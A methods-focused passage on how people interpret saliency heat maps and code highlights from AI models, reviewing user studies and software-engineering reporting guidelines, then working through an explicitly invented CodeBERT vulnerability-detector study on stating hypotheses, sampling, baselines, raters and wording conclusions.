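In a heat map, a darker colour means a higher score, which seems to leave less room for interpretation. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this with 50 crowdworkers. Each read 150 short English reviews with coloured words and, for each one, rated how important one of the words had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so a word's colour was the only information about its importance.

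The ratings also depended on things that should not have mattered. Readers rated short words lower than their colour justified, and strongly positive or negative words higher. Sentence length and the number of examples a reader had already seen also affected the ratings. The effect of sentiment shows the influence of prior belief, because readers apparently assumed that a model judging reviews would give weight to the same words they did.

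The effect of word length has an obvious visual explanation, since a longer word fills a larger coloured area. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bar charts, the effect disappeared. In `max_value - min_value`, the minus sign has one coloured character and each name has nine, so a reader might underrate the operator even if all three have the same score. Nobody in the experiment read code, though, and programmers know that a single character can matter, so the effect may be weaker for them.

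A word's colour also affects how readers judge the words next to it. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that marking neighbouring words significantly changed a word's importance rating, and they question whether heat maps should colour single words at all. For code, colouring whole expressions or statements would reduce this effect, but whoever makes the heat map would have to choose how to combine the scores.

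Technical training does not stop people from trusting explanations too much. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) adds that people who have spent a long time building a model are more inclined to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. For example, a researcher who trained a vulnerability detector and sees `strcpy` highlighted may accept the explanation because they already consider `strcpy` unsafe.

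### Do highlights help programmers find faults?

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers three faulty Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex model and ten minutes to correct each. One program had no highlights. In another, the highlights marked the tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and in the third they marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to change.

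| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Other tokens changed | 20.7% | 19.1% | 12.9% |
| Usefulness of highlights, 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens brought no measurable benefit. Many of the highlights fell on correct code, such as `class`, `if` and `return`, or on new variable names, where the model had several equally good options. Programmers still changed highlighted tokens significantly more often than others. Highlighting the tokens most likely to be edited saved about a minute compared with highlighting low-probability tokens. Its advantage over no highlighting was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed were not significant.

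The highlights of likely edits came close to marking the correct fixes, because Vasconcelos and colleagues had asked other programmers to correct the same three programs and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed. The experiment therefore shows that highlights can help when they mark the faults, which attention maps and Grad-CAM often fail to do. Even good highlights can be incomplete. In one program, deleting the single highlighted `0` made every test pass but left a bug that the tests did not cover.

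Trust is a separate question from success. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people with programming experience nine real proposed changes to Python code. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each change. Participants saw the recommendation alone, the recommendation with review comments, or the recommendation with review comments, highlighted code and a detailed explanation of each highlight.

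| | Recommendation only | With comments | With comments and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Agreed with the AI | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| Seconds per decision | 164 | 148 | 166 |

People reported the most trust in the version with highlights but followed the AI most often when they saw only comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give reviewers more to object to, and every written response that expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning did come from the version with highlights. But the two explained versions did not differ significantly in either trust or agreement. The clear differences were from the bare recommendation, which people trusted less than the highlighted version and followed less often than the commented version.

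They also suggest that the extra disagreement could reflect better-calibrated trust. This experiment does not directly support that, because the AI's recommendation always matched the project's actual decision, so participants who disagreed with the AI also disagreed with the project. Testing whether explanations protect people from bad advice would require including some bad advice, which the researchers propose for future work. A randomisation error also paired some proposals with some versions more often than intended, so part of the difference may come from the proposals.

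GPT-4o selected the highlights in this study itself, so they were not attribution scores either. It wrote its review first and then, in response to a second prompt, explained the review and selected the relevant code. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may be after-the-fact rationalisations. The rise in reported trust therefore shows that people respond to explanations whose faithfulness nobody has established.

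Such explanations can support a wrong warning as easily as a correct one. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) describes an early version of a tool that explains security warnings to developers. Some of its explanations presented false alarms as real vulnerabilities. The researchers attributed this to the tool reasoning about an isolated snippet of code.

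### How software-engineering papers judge explanations

If readers are this easy to influence, published explanations need some check besides the author's impression. Cao and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this. In the 108 papers they reviewed, from 2012 to 2024, many evaluations covered only particular properties, such as correctness or coherence, or relied on the researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Researchers had created about 28.7% of the benchmarks for their own studies, and a significant portion of these were not public or reusable. When each team tests its method on its own data, readers cannot tell whether one method is better than another or just had an easier test.

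Haji Mohammadkhani had reached a similar conclusion from a smaller review, which selected 24 studies from 869 search results and found a lack of standard measures for judging explanations. About 68% of the studies concerned software maintenance, particularly defect prediction, and most explained older models such as decision trees and random forests. Experience with those models transfers poorly to attention maps, because a researcher can follow the actual path to a prediction in a small decision tree and so has less need to test whether the explanation is faithful.

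### The case for looking at pictures anyway

Researchers still have reason to look at pictures, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for numerically, such as DeepWuKong's reliance on the numbering of variables. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* accepts that good visualisations are essential for building understanding, but objects to treating the intuition they provide as a finding before anyone has turned it into a hypothesis that could be proved false.

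*An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) shows that an informal reading can be useful. The researchers read the ten highest-scoring lines in each function. The detectors often highlighted loops, conditions, function signatures and memory operations such as `memcpy`, but also lines that print error messages. Memory operations are a sensible place to look for vulnerabilities, but error messages are more suspicious, because a detector might have learned that vulnerable functions in its training data tend to print them.

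The researchers also found that two of the models shared an average of 6.88 of their ten lines. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how long the functions were. Two random selections of ten lines would share an average of 6.7 lines in a 15-line function, but only two in a 50-line function.

The idea that error messages make the detector more likely to label a function unsafe is easy to test. A researcher could take functions that the detector labels safe, make two copies of each, add a line to one copy that prints an error message and a line to the other that prints a neutral message, and compare how often the label changes. If the error message changes the label no more often than the neutral one, the test does not support the idea. The researcher should use functions whose heat maps they have not yet seen, because the idea came from the others and is bound to fit them.

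## Guidelines for using these tools in software-engineering studies

A test of what a detector relies on is more convincing if the researchers set the test's rules before they see the results. Published software-engineering guidelines for planning and reporting such studies cover data, models and raters in general. The guidelines specific to heat maps and t-SNE plots come from other fields.

### What the published guidelines cover

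ACM SIGSOFT, the software-engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery, issues the field's official standards for evidence. Each of the 19 standards covers a common research method and divides its requirements into essential, desirable and extraordinary. *The General Standard* applies to every study that collects and analyses data. Supplements such as *Ethics (Engineering Research)* and *Sampling* cover matters that many methods share.

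After reviewing 128 papers, Watson, Cooper and colleagues (2020) drew up a five-step checklist in *A Systematic Literature Review on the Use of Deep Learning*. It runs from preparing the data to testing whether the model generalises, and lists what to report at each step. The checklist is needed because 55 of the 128 papers left out details of how they filtered their data, 45 left out hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers), and only about 5% used statistical tests.

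The newest set is *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-two researchers developed it from a position paper, *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (Wagner, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2024), and revised it as recently as June 2026. Each of its eight guidelines lists what researchers must do, mostly disclosures, and what they should do, mostly choices of method. Baltes and colleagues cite a check of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and had published materials. Only five sets were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

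These guidelines cover data, models, metrics, raters and charts, but none mentions attention weights, Grad-CAM or t-SNE. Baltes and colleagues distinguish seven types of study, none of which is about explaining a model's internal workings, though the closest is a study that presents a new tool. ACM SIGSOFT's supplement on charts mentions heat maps, but only as a way to compare quantities. A more specialised guideline for software engineers may exist, but the general ones leave authors to work out how the rules apply to these visualisations.

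The General Standard anticipates such gaps. Where no specific standard exists, it tells authors to apply published guidance, and where there is none of that either, it tells reviewers to devise a scheme for the method in question. So borrowing from other fields is legitimate. Four sources are useful here:

- From language processing, Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks good.
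- From computer security, Warnecke and colleagues' *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2020) proposes criteria that include the effect of removing the highest-ranked features and the stability of the explanation between runs.
- From computer vision comes the randomised-model test of Adebayo and colleagues.
- From research on visualisation comes the advice on t-SNE that Jeon and colleagues collected.

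### State the claim

The following invented study illustrates the rules. A team has fine-tuned CodeBERT to detect vulnerable C functions and wants to claim that the detector attends to unsafe memory calls, such as an unchecked `strcpy`.

"Attends to" could mean that these calls receive large attention weights, or that the verdict depends on them. For benchmarks, Baltes and colleagues recommend an operational definition, which states exactly what a researcher will measure and count. The same rule suits heat maps, because a vague claim can survive almost any result. The team writes down two hypotheses about functions that the detector correctly flags as vulnerable:

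- The unsafe memory call receives more attention per subtoken than another call in the same function.
- Deleting the unsafe call lowers the detector's score for "vulnerable" more than deleting the other call.

The unsafe call and the comparison call must each be a separate statement, so that deleting either one leaves the code syntactically valid. The comparison call must not handle memory, and the two calls must differ in length by no more than three subtokens.

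The second hypothesis is causal. Under ACM SIGSOFT's standard for data science, it is a mistake to claim causation without ruling out other explanations and at least proposing a mechanism. A heat map alone would not rule out other explanations or provide a mechanism. Deleting the call is an intervention, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, and deleting the comparison call controls for the damage that any deletion does.

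### Choose the tool

Baltes and colleagues require researchers to explain why each metric suits their study, and earlier use alone is not enough. A method can become popular without anyone having shown that it measures the right thing. The papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed often fall short of this standard. Some justified t-SNE as the "default option", and others cited the original UMAP paper as proof that UMAP preserves global structure, a claim that later tests contradict. By the same rule, researchers can't justify using attention weights just because LineVul used them.

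Baltes and colleagues also recommend established metrics, so that readers can compare studies. This can conflict with choosing a measure that fits the claim, since attention maps are an established choice. The simplest solution is to report both kinds of measure.

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| One token's embedding draws on another's in a given layer | Attention weights, with vector lengths |
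| A region contributes to the score at a given layer | Gradients multiplied by feature maps |
| The verdict depends on a statement | Edits to the statement, with comparison edits |
| Functions with the same label are near neighbours | Neighbour lists, with t-SNE as an illustration |
| Two groups are far apart | Distances between the original embeddings |

The team therefore uses attention weights to test its first hypothesis and deletion to test its second. Grad-CAM would require choosing a layer and wouldn't test either hypothesis, and t-SNE can't show which call caused the difference.

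ACM SIGSOFT's supplement calls for colours that vary in lightness and saturation instead of a rainbow palette, which is easy to do in a heat map. A t-SNE plot cannot meet the supplement's requirement that distances on paper be proportional to the values they represent, because t-SNE does not keep distances between embeddings in proportion. The supplement also calls for labelled axes, but labels on a t-SNE plot would wrongly suggest that the axes have meaning. An author who includes a t-SNE plot should leave the axes unlabelled and explain why in the caption.

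### Fix the settings in advance

CodeBERT produces 144 attention maps for one function, and different ways of averaging and thresholding them produce many more. A team that chooses its settings after seeing the results can therefore find support for almost anything. The strictest remedy, described in ACM SIGSOFT's supplement on registered reports, is for authors to submit their plan to a journal or conference and have it accepted before they collect the data. They may depart from the plan if they justify the change, but not in response to the data, and they must label any unplanned analysis as exploratory.

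The General Standard lists this only as desirable, and a small team may not find a journal that offers it. A public, time-stamped plan gives much of the protection at little cost. The plan for the example fixes these settings:

- The attention weights come from the opening marker in the last layer, because the classifier uses only that marker's final embedding.
- The team averages the weights over the layer's 12 heads, then over the subtokens of each call.
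- Deletion removes the whole statement, including its semicolon, and changes nothing else.

The team chose these settings after trying several on 30 pilot functions, which it excludes from the main test. The supplement allows this use of pilot data. If someone later finds an attention head in layer 8 that highlights nearly every `strcpy`, the paper can report it as an exploratory result for others to test.

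Watson and colleagues ask authors to report both their final hyperparameters and how they found them. Baltes and colleagues require the model's exact version, the chosen settings and the date of the experiment, and recommend reporting default values too, since software updates can change them. For a t-SNE plot, this means listing the perplexity, the number of steps, the starting positions and the software version. Jeon and colleagues cite Kobak and others, who recommend PCA for the starting positions. Jeon and colleagues also list variants that correct particular weaknesses, such as densMAP, which better preserves how dense each cluster is.

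### Draw the sample

ACM SIGSOFT's supplement on sampling requires authors to state the goal of the sample, how they drew it and how large it is. If the sample is meant to be representative, they must also name the population and explain how each step could have introduced bias. Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because the list researchers draw from may already be biased. These rules exclude the common practice of printing three striking heat maps without saying where they came from.

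No guideline sets a minimum number of functions. Under the General Standard, reviewers should not demand one unless they can justify it with a power analysis (a calculation of how many cases a study needs to detect an effect) or a comparable argument for qualitative work. Baltes and colleagues note that researchers in related fields often use 100 comparisons without justifying the number.

If the detector treated both calls alike, deleting the unsafe one would lower the score more in about half of the functions. The team decides that a share of 65% would be large enough to matter. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

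*n* = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5))² ≈ 85

A share of 55% would need almost 800 functions, so a study of this size can't rule out a weak effect.

Some memory calls will turn out to be safe, so the team draws 120 functions. A script picks one function from each of 120 projects that were not in the training data, because functions from the same project are often similar and would not be independent evidence. The script then picks one memory call and one comparison call in each function. The sample includes only functions that the detector flagged correctly, so the team cannot use the study to explain the detector's misses or false alarms.

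### Add baselines

Watson and colleagues ask authors to compare a neural network with simpler models, and Baltes and colleagues recommend a baseline that uses no language model. These performance comparisons would show whether the detector is worth using instead of the alternatives, but not whether its heat map reflects anything it learned, so baselines for the explanation have to come from other sources.

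The randomised-model test takes the least effort. The team makes five copies of the detector with random parameters and runs both parts of the study on each. If the copies also favour unsafe calls, the result comes from the layout of the code or the design of the network.

A random copy has learned neither C nor vulnerabilities, so it differs from the detector in two ways. The team therefore adds a version of CodeBERT that has not been fine-tuned but has already learned general patterns in code. This version has no trained classifier, so the team can use it only in the attention test.

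Baltes and colleagues also recommend repeating experiments and justifying the number of repetitions. Studies of attention have a specific reason to retrain the model, because Wiegreffe and Pinter found that equally good models can have different attention maps. The team trains three detectors from different random starts, names one in advance as the main result, and samples only functions that all three flag. Three detectors are too few to estimate the variation between training runs well. Baltes and colleagues acknowledge that more repetitions use more energy, and a team with a larger model might be able to train it only once. That team should then say that its findings describe a single trained model.

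The test takes comparatively little compute. Each model runs three times on each function, once on the original code and once with each of the two deletions, so testing the three detectors and five random copies on 120 functions takes 2,880 runs.

### Use independent raters

A `strcpy` call is safe if an earlier line has checked the length of the input, so someone has to judge each call. ACM SIGSOFT's supplement on raters requires authors to have at least two raters work independently or to justify using only one. If there are two or more raters, the paper must explain how they settled disagreements and report a suitable measure of agreement.

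The supplement doesn't cover blinding, which is very important for heat maps. A rater who has seen `strcpy` highlighted in dark red may be quicker to call it unsafe. The team's two raters therefore see only the code, without the heat map, the detector's score or the dataset label.

Baltes and colleagues recommend human validation where no benchmark measures the quality in question, while Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness. The team can follow both recommendations by having its raters judge the code and using the deletion test to assess faithfulness.

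Baltes and colleagues suggest that raters first work through some examples together and write down rules for deciding. The team uses the 30 pilot functions for this. The raters then label the other 120 functions separately. Both label the memory call unsafe in 85 functions and safe in 25, and they disagree on ten. They agree on 92% of the calls, but Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.78 because most calls are unsafe.

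The guidelines disagree about how to treat low agreement between raters. Baltes and colleagues adopt Krippendorff's thresholds, under which data with an alpha below 0.667 should be discarded, values from 0.667 up to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions, and values of 0.8 or more are reliable. Under ACM SIGSOFT's supplement, low agreement is not a valid reason to criticize a study if no threshold has evidence behind it and the authors acknowledge the problem. A reviewer could use the first rule to question the team's data and the second to accept it. The sensible course is to report 0.78, call the ratings tentative, and check whether the result changes without the ten disputed judgments.

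Strict thresholds would also affect published work. If the thresholds for alpha carry over to kappa, agreement between the programmers who marked important words for Kou and colleagues would fall in the tentative range. The two coders in Jeon and colleagues' review of t-SNE misuse began with a kappa of 0.62 and resolved their disagreements in three rounds of discussion.

At five minutes per function, rating takes each person ten hours, which makes it the most time-consuming stage for a small team. Baltes and colleagues allow a single rater to continue once two or more raters have kept alpha above 0.8 for two or three groups of examples. Narrowing the claim also saves time. The C function `gets` has no way to limit how much it writes, so a study of `gets` alone would need no raters, but its conclusion would apply only to calls to that function.

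### Report every result

The raters discuss the ten disputed calls and classify five as unsafe and five as safe. This gives 90 functions with an unsafe call and 30 with a safe one. The table shows the number of those 90 functions in which each hypothesis held.

| Result in 90 functions | Main detector | Two retrained detectors | CodeBERT before fine-tuning | Random copies, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
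| Unsafe call received more attention | 70 | 68 and 73 | 66 | 47 |
| Deleting the unsafe call lowered the score more | 61 | 57 and 64 | – | 46 |

The counts for the random copies are close to the 45 expected by chance, so the layout of the code does not explain the detector's results. But CodeBERT already gave unsafe calls more attention in 66 functions before it was trained to detect vulnerabilities. Most of the pattern in the heat maps therefore came from CodeBERT's general training. Without the CodeBERT baseline, the team would have attributed the pattern to what the detector learned about security.

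The 30 functions with safe memory calls also cast doubt on the claim. In 19 of them (63%), deleting the safe call lowered the score more than deleting the comparison call did, compared with 68% for unsafe calls. The detector may respond to memory calls in general, safe or unsafe, but 30 functions are too few to tell.

The General Standard warns against reporting only the tests that gave significant results, and it does not allow reviewers to reject a study for negative ones. Baltes and colleagues recommend sorting a model's failures into categories and giving the frequency of each. They have benchmark scores in mind, but the same analysis helps to explain why a hypothesis failed. The team examines the 29 functions in which deleting the unsafe call did not have the larger effect:

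- In 12 functions, another memory call remained after the deletion and may have been enough for the verdict.
- In nine, neither deletion changed the score by more than 0.01.
- In eight, deleting the comparison call had the larger effect, and in five of these the call printed an error message.

The last group suggests a possible shortcut, which the team can present as a hypothesis for a new study.

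A script randomly selects three functions for the printed heat maps, two in which deletion supported the claim and one in which it did not. This roughly matches the ratio in the data. The other maps go into the supplementary material. No guideline prescribes this, but it applies the sampling rules to the part of the paper that readers are most likely to look at.

### Word the conclusion

The General Standard requires conclusions to answer the research question and rest on explicit evidence. Among its examples of bad practice are papers that acknowledge limitations and then draw conclusions as though those limitations did not exist. A weak conclusion for this study would read:

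> Our heat maps show that the detector understands unsafe memory handling and focuses on the calls that cause vulnerabilities.

The study did not measure understanding, and the raters did not determine which call caused each vulnerability. The sentence also gives no numbers and ignores the safe calls. A sound version would read:

> In 61 of 90 correctly flagged functions (68%, 95% confidence interval 58% to 77%), deleting an unsafe memory call lowered the detector's score more than deleting another call of similar length. Deleting a safe memory call had a similar effect in 19 of 30 functions, so we cannot tell whether the detector distinguishes unsafe calls from safe ones. Unsafe calls received more attention than the comparison calls in 70 of 90 functions, but this was already true of 66 before we trained the model on vulnerabilities.

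The confidence interval covers only sampling error, not raters' mistakes or the choice of settings, which is one reason to include a separate paragraph on threats to validity.

Such paragraphs are often poor. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 72 security and software-engineering papers in which every paper had at least one problem specific to language models, and the authors had discussed only 15.7% of the problems found. They also object to lists of generic threats that don't explain how each one affects the study. This is a typical example:

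> Our results may not generalise to other models and datasets. Interpreting heat maps is partly subjective, so two authors checked the results to reduce bias.

Almost any paper could print these sentences, and a reader could not use them to decide how far to trust the result. The team can be more specific:

We trained one CodeBERT design three times and studied only C functions that all three detectors flagged correctly, so our findings do not cover missed vulnerabilities, false alarms or larger models. Deleting a memory call can leave later lines using a variable that was never filled. The comparison calls only partly control for this, so some of the effect may come from unusual code. Our raters' agreement (alpha = 0.78) makes their judgements tentative, but the share was still 68% (58 of 85) without the calls they disagreed on. We fixed the layer and the averaging before the test and do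 not know whether other layers would give the same result.
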